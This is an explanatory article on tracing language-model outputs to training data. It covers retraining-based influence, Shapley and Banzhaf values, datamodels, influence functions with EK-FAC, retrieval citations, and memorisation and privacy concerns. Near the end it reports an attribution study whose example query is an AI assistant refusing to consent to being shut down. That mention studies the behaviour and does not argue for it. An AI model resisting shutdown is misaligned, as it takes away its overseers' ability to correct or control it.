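# Tracing AI outputs to training data: attribution methods, memorisation and disclosure duties

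## What it means to trace an output to training data

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to what a machine-learning model outputs or does. It applies to image generators and simple classifiers, but much of the current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which pieces of training data to attribute it to, and how to measure the data's influence on it. The behaviour, which researchers call the query, is usually one output, or a prompt and its output together. The pieces are usually whole examples, such as a web page or a paragraph, although some methods use fragments of words and others use entire datasets.

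### How a language model takes in its data

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. It writes by picking one of those tokens, adding it to the sequence and repeating. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and even a fairly small model has a billion of them.

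Training sets the model's parameters. For each example, the loss measures how badly the model predicted the tokens that came next. The gradient contains one number per parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The training program uses the gradient to adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves to the next batch of examples.

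Most of a model's training happens in pretraining, when it learns to predict the text of a very large general corpus, largely web pages. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of chosen examples to shape how the model answers. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data of its OLMo models. For one of them, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The final stage, which turns the pretrained model into an assistant, accounts for about one token in three thousand.

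Each of those documents changed the model's parameters by tiny amounts, on top of the changes caused by all the others. The finished model contains the sum of these changes rather than the documents as files, so nobody can simply look up where an output came from. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) still describes finding the most influential training data as a fundamental open problem.

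### Three questions about one sentence

Take an invented case. Someone asks a model about an obscure lighthouse, and it answers that the first keeper was a retired schoolteacher who "kept the lamp lit and the door shut". Suppose the fact is true. Asking where the sentence came from can mean at least three different things:

- **Removal.** Which training examples would have changed the answer, had the developer left them out and trained the model again?
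- **Matching text.** Which training documents contain these words?
- **Factual support.** Which documents give a reader good reason to believe that the keeper was a schoolteacher?

Suppose a county history in the corpus supports the claim about the keeper's former job but shares no phrase with the answer. An obituary of an unrelated innkeeper contains the phrase about the lamp and the door word for word, but doesn't support the claim. Several hundred pages about other lighthouses mention keepers who used to teach. Removing the county history might change the answer. Removing the pages about other lighthouses might change it instead, if the model had learned from them that keepers were often schoolteachers and guessed. It's also possible that removing any single document would make no difference. If forty websites carry the county history, deleting one copy probably changes nothing, even though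 deleting all forty would.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, give this distinction the names that some later work has adopted. A corroborative attribution identifies a source whose content supports the output, and the test may be an exact match, a valid paraphrase or logical entailment. A contributive attribution identifies a training source without which the model would have behaved differently. Corroboration does not depend on the model. If a second model wrote the same sentence about the lighthouse, the same county history would support it, even if neither developer had trained on that history. Contribution depends on a particular model and its training set. Worledge and colleagues put matching text and factual support in the same class, but separating them is useful because a dispute about copying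 concerns the wording, while a fact-check concerns the content.

Asking whether an output would change if a training example were removed also requires deciding what counts as a change. Most methods measure the change in loss on the original answer. Researchers call the effect of retraining without one example its leave-one-out influence. Worledge and colleagues point out that the loss can change while the meaning stays the same. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the model retrained without a source would answer "at least 3,000 kilometres", that source contributed to the content. If it would answer "3,475,000 metres", the content is the same, though the loss on the original wording might differ considerably. They propose tests that compare the meaning of the two answers, but in 2023 they knew of none that had been built for language models.

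### Evidence that the answers come apart

The lighthouse is made up, but the same split shows up in real models. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text and asked it to complete several thousand factual statements. They then ranked the training passages behind each answer in different ways. One was BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Another was their own method, TrackStar, which estimates influence from gradients. BM25 was clearly better at finding passages that contain the fact. But when the researchers gave the finished model one extra training step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer over two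 and a half times as much. (Adding a passage at the end is only a stand-in for removing it from the start, which nobody could afford to do thousands of times at this scale.)

Some individual results are odd. The model correctly completed a statement that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top-ranked passage was a biography of a political science professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model lacks information about the person and relies on statistical associations, such as those between names and nationalities. If so, the professor's biography is a reasonable answer to the removal question, though it is useless as a citation. For a statement that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and games, which looks like an error in the method.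 An outsider can't easily tell whether a single strange result reflects the model's statistical associations or an error in the method.

Chang and colleagues also found that the gap narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, with the influential passages containing the fact more often, but it had not closed in their largest model. Current frontier models are far larger, so the gap may be smaller in them. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) used smaller models and checked by retraining where each fact or grammatical pattern came from. It likewise found that the examples with high influence scores were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern.

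These results rest on estimates of influence, which can be wrong. Retraining gives more direct evidence. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) identified facts that two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, had newly learned during a short stretch of pretraining. They replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both halves of a fact (both "Paris" and "France", say), then reran the stretch from the start. Accuracy on those facts fell, but stayed between 30.7 and 66.5 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. The learning disappeared only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half, which was between 17% and 44% of the documents.

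This experiment doesn't rule out that earlier stretches of training contained the same pairs. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) filtered a whole corpus. They continued training an English model on Persian text after deleting every Persian sentence that contained both the subject and the object of a chosen fact. Deleting those sentences didn't remove the signal. When they deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject, most of the facts that the model knew in English failed to appear in Persian. Much of what survived the lighter filter must therefore have come from other Persian sentences about the same subject. Some of those sentences may well carry the fact. For example, "He died in Princeton" would pass a filter that removes only sentences containing both "Einstein" and "Princeton". Others presumably just narrow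 the options. Either way, a list of the sentences that name both parts of a fact would have left out much of the text the model learned it from.

A document can also resemble an output without supporting its factual claims. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote 3,537 fake encyclopaedia articles about things that do not exist and trained nine open models on them. For each article they also made "anti-documents", which keep the name, the topic and much of the wording but drop or alter the facts needed to answer a question. A method that relies on resemblance will tend to rank the anti-document high. Over a mix of plain and disguised questions, the best of eleven ordinary search methods put a true source in its top ten 37.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for a ranker trained to reject anti-documents. Even a perfect score would not show whether removing a source from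 the training data would change the output. Li and colleagues describe influence methods as addressing a separate, causal question.

### One word for several things

Papers use inconsistent terms for these two questions. Chang and colleagues reserve "attribution" for factual support and call the training data's effect on the output "influence". Li and colleagues use "training data attribution" in the title of a study of support. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines the term as finding the most influential examples, but instead retrieves the training passages most similar in meaning to the output. The older terms in *TRAK* (2023), a paper on a gradient-based method, are clearer. "Fact tracing" is the search for a source that supports a text, and "behavior tracing" is the search for the data that made the model produce it.

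A simple check on any claim to have traced an output to training data is whether the method used the model at all. BM25 does not, so *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) used it as a baseline to find out how far fact tracing could get without access to a model. Such a method can find good evidence for a statement, but it can't by itself establish what a particular model learned from.

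### Pages fetched at answer time

Many chatbots now answer with links, mostly to pages found through retrieval-augmented generation. The system runs a search when the question arrives, pastes text from the pages it finds into the prompt, and has the model write an answer with that text as context. This does not change the model's parameters. The links show which pages supplied text for the prompt, not what the model learned from during training. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats tracing to training data and tracing to external data as separate fields.

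In the lighthouse case, a chatbot might fetch a tourist board's page from last month and cite it, even though the model had already learned the fact from the county history during pretraining. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) ask whether the tourist board should then get less credit, but leave the question open. They also note that the generated text can misrepresent the page it cites, so a reader has to open the link to check.

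OLMoTrace searches the training data for word-for-word matches to an answer the model has already written, and shows the matching documents beside it. On screen it can look like a system that retrieves documents before answering, but its search has no effect on the answer. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the output or as supporting evidence for it.

Wührl and colleagues describe a deal that already ties payment to retrieved pages, between ProRata, a company with an AI "answer engine", and an organisation that represents 99% of the Danish news industry. ProRata advertises that it shares half its revenue with content partners, and the agreement specifies retrieval as the means of attribution. Retrieval has a fairly obvious advantage because a system can log each page it fetches, whereas nobody has a comparable log of how much each newspaper contributed to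 the model's parameters.

### Who wants attribution

Developers want to trace outputs to find the cause of a fault or other unexpected behaviour. In a small-scale example, *Small edits, large models* (2026) traced a model's answers about animal welfare through a training set of 236 documents. In each of five training runs, the ten most influential documents were all Wikipedia edits by animal advocates. On general questions about the same subjects, those edits ranked no higher than chance would predict. To repair a fault, it may not be enough to know which documents would change the output if removed. Worledge and colleagues argue that influential documents can be unrelated in content to the bad output, and that deleting them may not change the meaning of the model's answers.

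Rights holders differ in whether they want credit or payment. Wührl and colleagues contrast a novelist, who may accept training if it pays, with academics, who value citations. Rights holders also differ in what they want traced. A scientist cares about claims, while a novelist may care about style or the arc of a plot, which a search for matching words will not find. Payment also requires a complete list of contributors, because anyone the method misses goes unpaid. If every matching document earns a share, people can profit by publishing copies, so Wührl and colleagues suggest crediting the oldest. Tracing matters to users as well, since someone who publishes a model's sentence may be plagiarising without knowing it.

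People asking about their own data usually want to know whether a model learned from it, or whether a deletion worked. Those asking about deletion hope to show that no output still depends on the record. An empty list of influential examples would suggest this, but only if the attribution method rarely misses any. Regulators and auditors want to trace a harmful output to whoever can fix it. Sometimes they need less, and one criterion that Wührl and colleagues include is simply whether the developer used the data in any capacity, regardless of the output. This is the easiest kind of attribution to provide if the developer cooperates, but it is very hard to establish otherwise.

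### Where attribution works best

Attribution is clearest when a model depends heavily on one source. Nobody can usefully name the document behind "grass is green", because millions of documents each contributed almost nothing. But suppose only one page in the corpus contained both a fact about a lighthouse keeper and a particular phrase about the lamp, and the model reproduced them together. Tests based on removal, matching text and factual support would then most likely all identify that page.

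When an output exactly matches a training example that had a large influence on it, the model has, for practical purposes, kept a copy of that example. Worledge and colleagues describe memorisation, a model's retention of a specific training example, in nearly the same way. If the example is a chapter of a novel on sale, its author has a complaint about copying, and if it is somebody's medical history, the complaint is about privacy.

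Showing the source of an output can do further harm because it exposes the training text itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make copyrighted and personal material in the training data easier to find. For example, a tool that gives a patient proof that a model learned from her records might also show those records to anyone who types the right question.

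## Measuring influence by retraining the model

The most direct way to find out what a document contributed to an output is to delete it, train the model again and compare. For a training set D, a training example z and a query q, the leave-one-out influence of z on q is

$$I(z, q) = L(q; D \setminus z) - L(q; D)$$

L(q; D) is the loss on the query for a model trained on all of D, and L(q; D∖z) is the loss for one trained on everything except z. If the loss on the lighthouse answer is 1.2 with the county history in the corpus and 1.5 without it, the county history's influence is 0.3. A positive value means the example made the output more likely.

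*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces leave-one-out influence to work on regression from 1982. The measure needs no assumptions about the model's design or the shape of its loss. Influence functions, which estimate the same quantity from gradients, do need such assumptions, and some of these are known to fail for neural networks. This is why many methods that need less computation are designed to approximate leave-one-out influence.

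Measuring the influence of every example in a training set of n examples by retraining takes n + 1 trainings. For the OLMo corpus of 3.2 billion documents, that would take about 6,000 years if the runs were done one at a time and each took a minute, and pretraining takes far longer than that. The runs could be done in parallel, and keeping all the finished models would make it possible to answer further queries without more training, but that would mean storing 3.2 billion models. Even spot checks take a lot of compute. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, still call it computationally prohibitive to verify attributions by retraining large models.

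### The same data with another seed

Besides being expensive, retraining gives results that vary by chance. Training starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models. If a document has a small effect, comparing a single run with it to a single run without it will mostly measure the difference between seeds.

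Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, tested how much influence estimates change with the random seed. They used images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and estimated how much each one helped a classifier's accuracy on other images, repeating this five times with different seeds. For leave-one-out influence, the average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001, where 1 means that two runs put the images in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) likewise found that noise often dominates attribution scores, and that larger models amplify it.

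Averaging over many seeds reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many models. An average describes what this kind of training tends to produce, whereas a novelist who objects to a particular chatbot is asking about one finished model. *MAGIC* (2025) makes this distinction and proposes holding the randomness fixed, so that any change in the output must come from the data. A developer deciding whether to drop a source from the next training run would presumably prefer the average.

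Other researchers have built the randomness into the definition of influence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) defines an example's influence as how removing it changes the distribution of models that training could produce. The change can be in the mean or the variance, so an example can count as influential if it makes the output less predictable without changing the average. *f-INE* (2025) defines influence as how easily one can distinguish the results of training with the example from the results of training without it.

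### Two copies of one sentence

Leave-one-out influence also misses the combined effect of examples, and averaging over seeds doesn't fix this. Suppose a sentence occurs in two documents, A and B, and either one is enough for the model to reproduce it. The output scores 1 if the model writes the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. A model trained on both documents scores 1. Without A it still scores 1, because B remains, so the leave-one-out influence of A is 0. The influence of B is 0 for the same reason, even though removing both documents lowers the score to 0.

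Exact copies are the extreme case, but Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples often have a combined effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. Testing every group is infeasible at scale, since 3.2 billion documents form about five billion billion pairs alone.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is one way to divide the credit. If we add the documents to the training set one at a time, in random order, and retrain after each addition, each document gets credit for the change in the output when it is added. Its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. A gets the full 1 in the half of the orders where it comes before B and 0 in the rest, so its average is 1/2, and so is B's. With k copies, only the first one added changes the output, and each is equally likely to be first, so each gets 1/k.

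Written as a formula, the Shapley value of example i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus i} \frac{v(S \cup i) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where v(S) is the score of a model trained on the subset S. The bracketed term counts how many subsets of that size exist, which gives every size of subset the same total weight.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied this to training data under the name Data Shapley, with the aim of paying people fairly for their data. They set three conditions for fairness: an example that never changes the score gets nothing, two examples with identical effects get the same value, and values add up across separate measures of performance. Leave-one-out influence meets all three, as Wang and Jia set out, although Ghorbani and Zou wrote that only the Shapley value does. The Shapley value is the only one that also meets a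 fourth condition, that the values of all the examples add up to the score of the full model. For the two copies, the Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2 add up to 1, while the leave-one-out values add up to 0. The fourth condition isn't needed for ranking examples, but it matters a good deal for dividing a sum of money.

### Sampling instead of trying every subset

Computing an exact Shapley value requires a model for every subset of the n training examples, and there are 2ⁿ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the value by sampling. They shuffle the examples, add them one by one, retrain each time and record each gain in the model's score. Once the score is close to that of the full model, they stop and count the remaining gains as zero. They repeat this with new shuffles and average the results. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the estimates usually settle after about as many shuffles as there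 are examples. For a thousand examples, that could mean up to a million trainings.

This is feasible for small models. Ghorbani and Zou valued the records of 1,000 patients in a simple model that predicts breast cancer. They also valued whole sources, treating each of 22 British health centres as a single contributor. Grouping data by source would also make it easier to divide credit among publishers than among pages. For predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that its patients were unusual, because age was the best predictor overall but the diagnosed patients in Nottingham were not significantly older than the healthy ones. Anyone designing a payment scheme would have to decide how to treat contributors with negative values.

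Shapley values also suffer from training noise. In Wang and Jia's test their rank correlation across seeds was only 0.038. Wang and Jia propose the Banzhaf value instead, which gives every subset the same weight whatever its size:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus i} \left[ v(S \cup i) - v(S) \right]$$

One way to estimate an example's value is to train many models, flipping a coin for each example to decide whether it is in a model's training set. The estimated value of example i is the average score of the models trained with it minus the average score of those trained without it. Every model helps to estimate the value of every example, whereas a leave-one-out run tests only one.

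The rank correlation across seeds rose to 0.856, but stable rankings aren't always the most useful. When Wang and Jia used the values to find examples they had deliberately mislabelled, the Banzhaf value did best on six of thirteen datasets and the Shapley value on three.

Deng and colleagues' survey shows how closely the three measures are related. In each of them, every other example is in the training set with some probability t. Leave-one-out influence sets t to 1, the Banzhaf value sets it to 1/2, and the Shapley value averages over all values of t from 0 to 1. With k interchangeable copies, a copy earns credit only when the other k − 1 are all absent, which has probability (1 − t)ᵏ⁻¹. The credit for each copy is then:

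| Measure | 2 copies | 10 copies | 40 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out influence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/512 | about 1 in 550 billion |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/40 |

If forty websites carry the county history, the Banzhaf value therefore gives each copy almost no credit, much like leave-one-out influence. The Shapley value still divides the full credit among the copies, but its estimates are noisier.

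### Datamodels

A related approach treats the effect of training data as something to predict. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, chose one test image at a time and trained many classifiers on random subsets of the training set. For each classifier they recorded which training images it had seen and how strongly it favoured the correct label for the test image. They then fitted a linear formula to these records:

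$$\text{predicted output}(S) = w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of training image i. The fitting procedure pushes most weights towards zero because most images should not affect a given prediction. The formula uses only whether each image was in the subset, not the image's content.

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train on a single chip, so training all of them would take about a week on a machine with eight chips. They used the same classifiers for every test image. On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was above 0.99, after they averaged the actual outputs over 100 training runs per half to remove noise from the random seed.

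The weights also worked for removals that were far from random. For each of 300 test images, Ilyas and colleagues used them to look for a small set of training images whose removal would make classifiers misclassify it. They estimated that removing fewer than 40 training images would be enough for a fifth of the test images. The best alternative method needed more than 600. Retraining confirmed that the removals worked for over 90% of the 300 test images.

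It is unclear why a simple sum predicts the result of training a neural network so well, and Ilyas and colleagues say they have very little justification for it. The sum must go wrong on duplicates. If two copies of an example are interchangeable, so that the output falls by 1 only when both are removed, the best linear fit over coin-flip subsets gives each copy a weight of 1/2. This fit correctly predicts the effect of removing both, but it also predicts that removing one lowers the output by 1/2, when the output would not change.

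Subset size also matters. A random half of a corpus would lack all forty copies of the county history less than once in a trillion draws, so the fit would have no results from models trained without it. A random tenth would lack them all about 1.5% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues saw this with real images, where 10% subsets revealed a group of near-duplicates that 50% subsets had missed. Small subsets have the opposite problem when an output depends on just a few examples, because nearly every subset lacks those examples and much else. A model trained on a tenth of the data may also be a poor guide to one trained on all of it.

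### The linear datamodeling score

Retraining on random subsets can also test attribution methods that don't themselves retrain. The standard test is the linear datamodeling score, which *TRAK* introduced. For one query it works like this:

1. Run the attribution method, which gives every training example a score.
2. Draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
3. Train a model on each subset and record its actual output on the query.
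4. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples in it. This sum is the predicted output.
5. Rank the subsets by predicted output and again by actual output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The final score is the average over many queries. A score of 1 means the method always put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means its ordering was no better than chance. Only the order counts, so the attribution scores can be in any units.

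In the two-copy example, four subsets contain neither copy, only A, only B, and both. Their actual outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Leave-one-out influence predicts 0 for all four, so it can't rank them. Shapley values predict 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which gives a rank correlation of 0.82 with the actual outputs. The correlation is below 1 because adding the second copy raises the predicted output but not the actual one.

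*TRAK* puts the number of models needed at 100 to 500, compared with tens or even hundreds of thousands for fitting datamodels. *dattri* (2024), which describes a software library for attribution, reports that in tests on small image classifiers the score varied little with the seed or the choice of subsets, except for methods that scored close to 0 anyway. Still, a good score shows that a method can predict the effect of removing a large random part of the data, but not necessarily the effect of deleting one web page.

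Pretraining a large language model even a hundred times is infeasible. Yu and colleagues therefore avoid retraining by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so that they know which documents it learned each fact from. Deleting all the documents for a fact should remove that fact from the model. But when several documents contain the same fact, this design can't measure how much each contributed.

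## Estimating influence from gradients

Most attribution methods avoid retraining by using an existing model's gradients to estimate what retraining would do. The oldest such estimate is the influence function. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) trace it to a 1974 statistics paper, and its use in deep learning to Koh and Liang (2017).

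The method changes a training example's weight by a tiny amount rather than deleting the example. It uses calculus to find the rate at which the best parameters change in response, then extrapolates linearly to estimate how they would change if the example were deleted.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over n training examples:

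$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. The best parameters become θ(ε), which minimise J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

$$H \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

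H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the training loss curves around θ*. Each example has a weight of 1/n in J, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting movement by the query's gradient turns it into a change in the query's loss:

$$I(z, q) \approx \frac{1}{n} \, \nabla L(q, \theta^*)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

This is easiest to read from right to left, starting with the training gradient, which is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. Removing z lets the parameters move in that direction, because training no longer minimises the loss on z. If the model already predicts z almost perfectly, the gradient is close to zero and removing z changes little.

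The inverse Hessian converts the training example's gradient into an estimated change in the parameters. The same gradient moves the parameters much further in directions where the loss is flat than in directions where it curves steeply, because a large move in a steep direction would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The query gradient then measures how much the change in the parameters affects the output in question.

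With this sign, a positive value means that the example made the output more likely, as in the definition of leave-one-out influence, but conventions vary. Sindlinger and colleagues note that Koh and Liang reported the effect of adding weight to an example, which flips the sign. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) also puts a minus in front. Anyone comparing scores from two tools should first check which sign convention each one uses.

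### The mean of five numbers

A simple example is a model that always predicts the same number, θ, which is its only parameter. If the model is fitted to the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with half the squared error, ½(θ − x)², as the loss, the best θ is the mean, 4.

For the value 10, the gradient is θ − x = 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere, so the Hessian and its inverse are both 1. The predicted movement of θ when 10 is absent is

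$$\frac{1}{5} \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.2$$

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, so the true movement is −1.5.

The estimate understates the change because it uses the curvature of all five points, and removing 10 also removes a fifth of that curvature. Dividing by 4 instead of 5 would have given exactly −1.5. For any extra weight ε on the value 10, the best θ is (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), and the influence function approximates this curve by its tangent at ε = 0. The error shrinks as the dataset grows, so with a million points the estimate would be off by about one part in a million. Removing a large share of the data at once would still produce a large error.

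Attributing a prediction requires a query, such as the value 7, on which the model has a loss of 4.5 and a gradient of −3. The influence of 10 on this query is 1/5 × (−3) × 1 × (−6) = 3.6, which predicts that removing 10 will make the model worse at predicting 7. Removing it actually raises the loss by 5.625. The estimate is further off here because the formula also treats the query's loss as a straight line. For a query of 1, the influence is −3.6 because removing 10 moves the model closer to 1.

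### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that θ* is a true minimum, where the gradient is zero, and that the Hessian is invertible. Neural networks usually meet neither condition.

Developers tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, either to save compute or to avoid overfitting. At such a point the gradient isn't zero, and the loss may even curve downwards in some directions. Large networks also have so many parameters that many different settings fit the data equally well. Suppose the model of the mean had two parameters, a and b, and predicted a + b. Then 1 and 3 would fit as well as 2 and 2, and the Hessian would be

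$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has no inverse. If the best parameters aren't unique to begin with, there is no single answer to where they move.

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the plain inverse multiplies the training gradient by 1,000, and damping with λ = 0.1 reduces that multiplier to about 10. In a direction with a curvature of 10, the same damping reduces the multiplier only from 0.1 to 0.099. Damping therefore mostly affects the flat directions, but it shrinks every estimate to some extent. In the example of the mean, λ = 0.1 changes the predicted movement from −1.2 to −1.09. No value of λ is obviously right. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer.

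Many implementations also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. This approximation treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, and it never has negative curvature.

### A different question from retraining

These repairs make the formula computable, but they also change what it estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

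1. Warm start. The formula describes a model that continues from its trained parameters, whereas retraining starts from scratch.
2. Proximity. Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
3. Non-convergence. If training stopped early, further training would change the model even with no example removed.
4. Linearisation. The formula follows a straight line instead of a curve, as with the mean.
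5. Solver error. Software computes the inverse only approximately.

Warm start, proximity and non-convergence accounted for most of the gap in the neural networks tested. All five parts of the gap were small in logistic regression, a simple model that meets the assumptions.

Bae and colleagues then defined a target that the estimates do match, the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained parameters θˢ, whether or not they are at a minimum, and minimises

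$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(f(\theta, x_i), f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

The term D measures how far the new prediction on each training example is from the trained model's prediction. The middle term favours a higher loss on z, and the last term is the damping penalty. The target is therefore the result of adjusting the trained model to predict z less well while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to where they were.

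To test this, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, from networks that classify handwritten digits, and compared the predicted and actual changes in test loss. For a plain network with two hidden layers, the influence estimates correlated at −0.55 with retraining from scratch and 0.98 with the new target. A correlation based on 20 deletions is noisy, but four other networks showed the same pattern, with at most 0.45 for retraining from scratch and at least 0.81 for the new target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, also reports that the original influence function performs poorly in practice, and presents this version as a way around its assumptions.

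Whether this matters depends on the use. Bae and colleagues argue that the new target works well for finding mislabelled examples, and that it avoids a problem with retraining, which mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of extra training. The new target is less suited to authorship disputes. A novelist may want to know what a chatbot would have written if it had never trained on her book, which is a question about retraining, but the estimate describes a small adjustment to a model that did train on it. Grosse and colleagues expect such local estimates to also miss larger changes, such as a reorganisation of the network's internal representations during training.

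### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries, which take up about four million terabytes at four bytes each. But the formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and one vector, which earlier work computed iteratively. This computation could take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and it had to be restarted for every new query.

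Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, replaces the matrix with one that is easy to invert. It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of curvature for each weight matrix. Take a weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs. It has 4 million parameters, so its block still has 16 trillion entries. But the gradient at each token is a product of two short vectors: the 1,000 inputs, a, and the gradient with respect to the 4,000 outputs, s. K-FAC assumes that a and s vary independently, which gives

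$$G \approx \mathbb{E}[a a^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[s s^\top]$$

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The two factors have 1 million and 16 million entries, and inverting each one separately gives the inverse of the whole block.

The independence assumption is crude. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, derives 4 million directions from the two factors, then measures the curvature along each direction again without assuming independence. Damping also becomes simple, because it just adds λ to each curvature value.

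Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the iterative procedure on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. The two methods matched Bae and colleagues' target about equally well, and both did better than a plain dot product of gradients, which leaves out curvature. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than the iterative procedure when handling several queries at once. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that, on a far smaller model, a rival method that keeps only the directions of strongest curvature gave poor estimates and needed about 120 times as much computation per pair of examples.

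After this, the training gradients take the most compute. Searching a whole pretraining corpus requires a gradient for every sequence, which takes about as much compute as pretraining did. Computing the gradients once and reusing them helps, but full gradients are too large to store.

Random projection shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. The dot products between the shortened vectors stay close to those between the originals. The software from *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a version that shortens a and s to 64 numbers each, so a weight matrix contributes 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers instead of several million.

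A developer can save the shortened gradients of all the training examples on disk as an index. For each new query, the developer then computes only the query's gradient and searches the index for the vectors with the largest dot products. TrackStar compresses gradients for this purpose, but its index can still be very large. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested TrackStar with 1,024 numbers per weight matrix. For a model with 100 weight matrices, that is about 200 kilobytes per document at two bytes per number. An index of the whole OLMo corpus would need about 650 terabytes, far more than the text itself.

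### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to was an image model with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on four of Anthropic's research language models, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They compressed the query gradients so that a single pass over the training data could serve many queries. Even so, they could search only part of the corpus, which for most experiments meant at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens.

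One query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top 20 sequences all shared short strings of words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little or nothing to do with its subject; one of them was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top sequence was a science fiction passage in which the computer Hal asks the crew why they can't stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert.

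A word problem about selling clips showed a similar contrast. The smallest model's results included a legal text about clips in a lift accident, while the largest model's top result was a worked trigonometry problem. The models differed less on simple facts. For a query about the usual measure of inflation, even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the answer.

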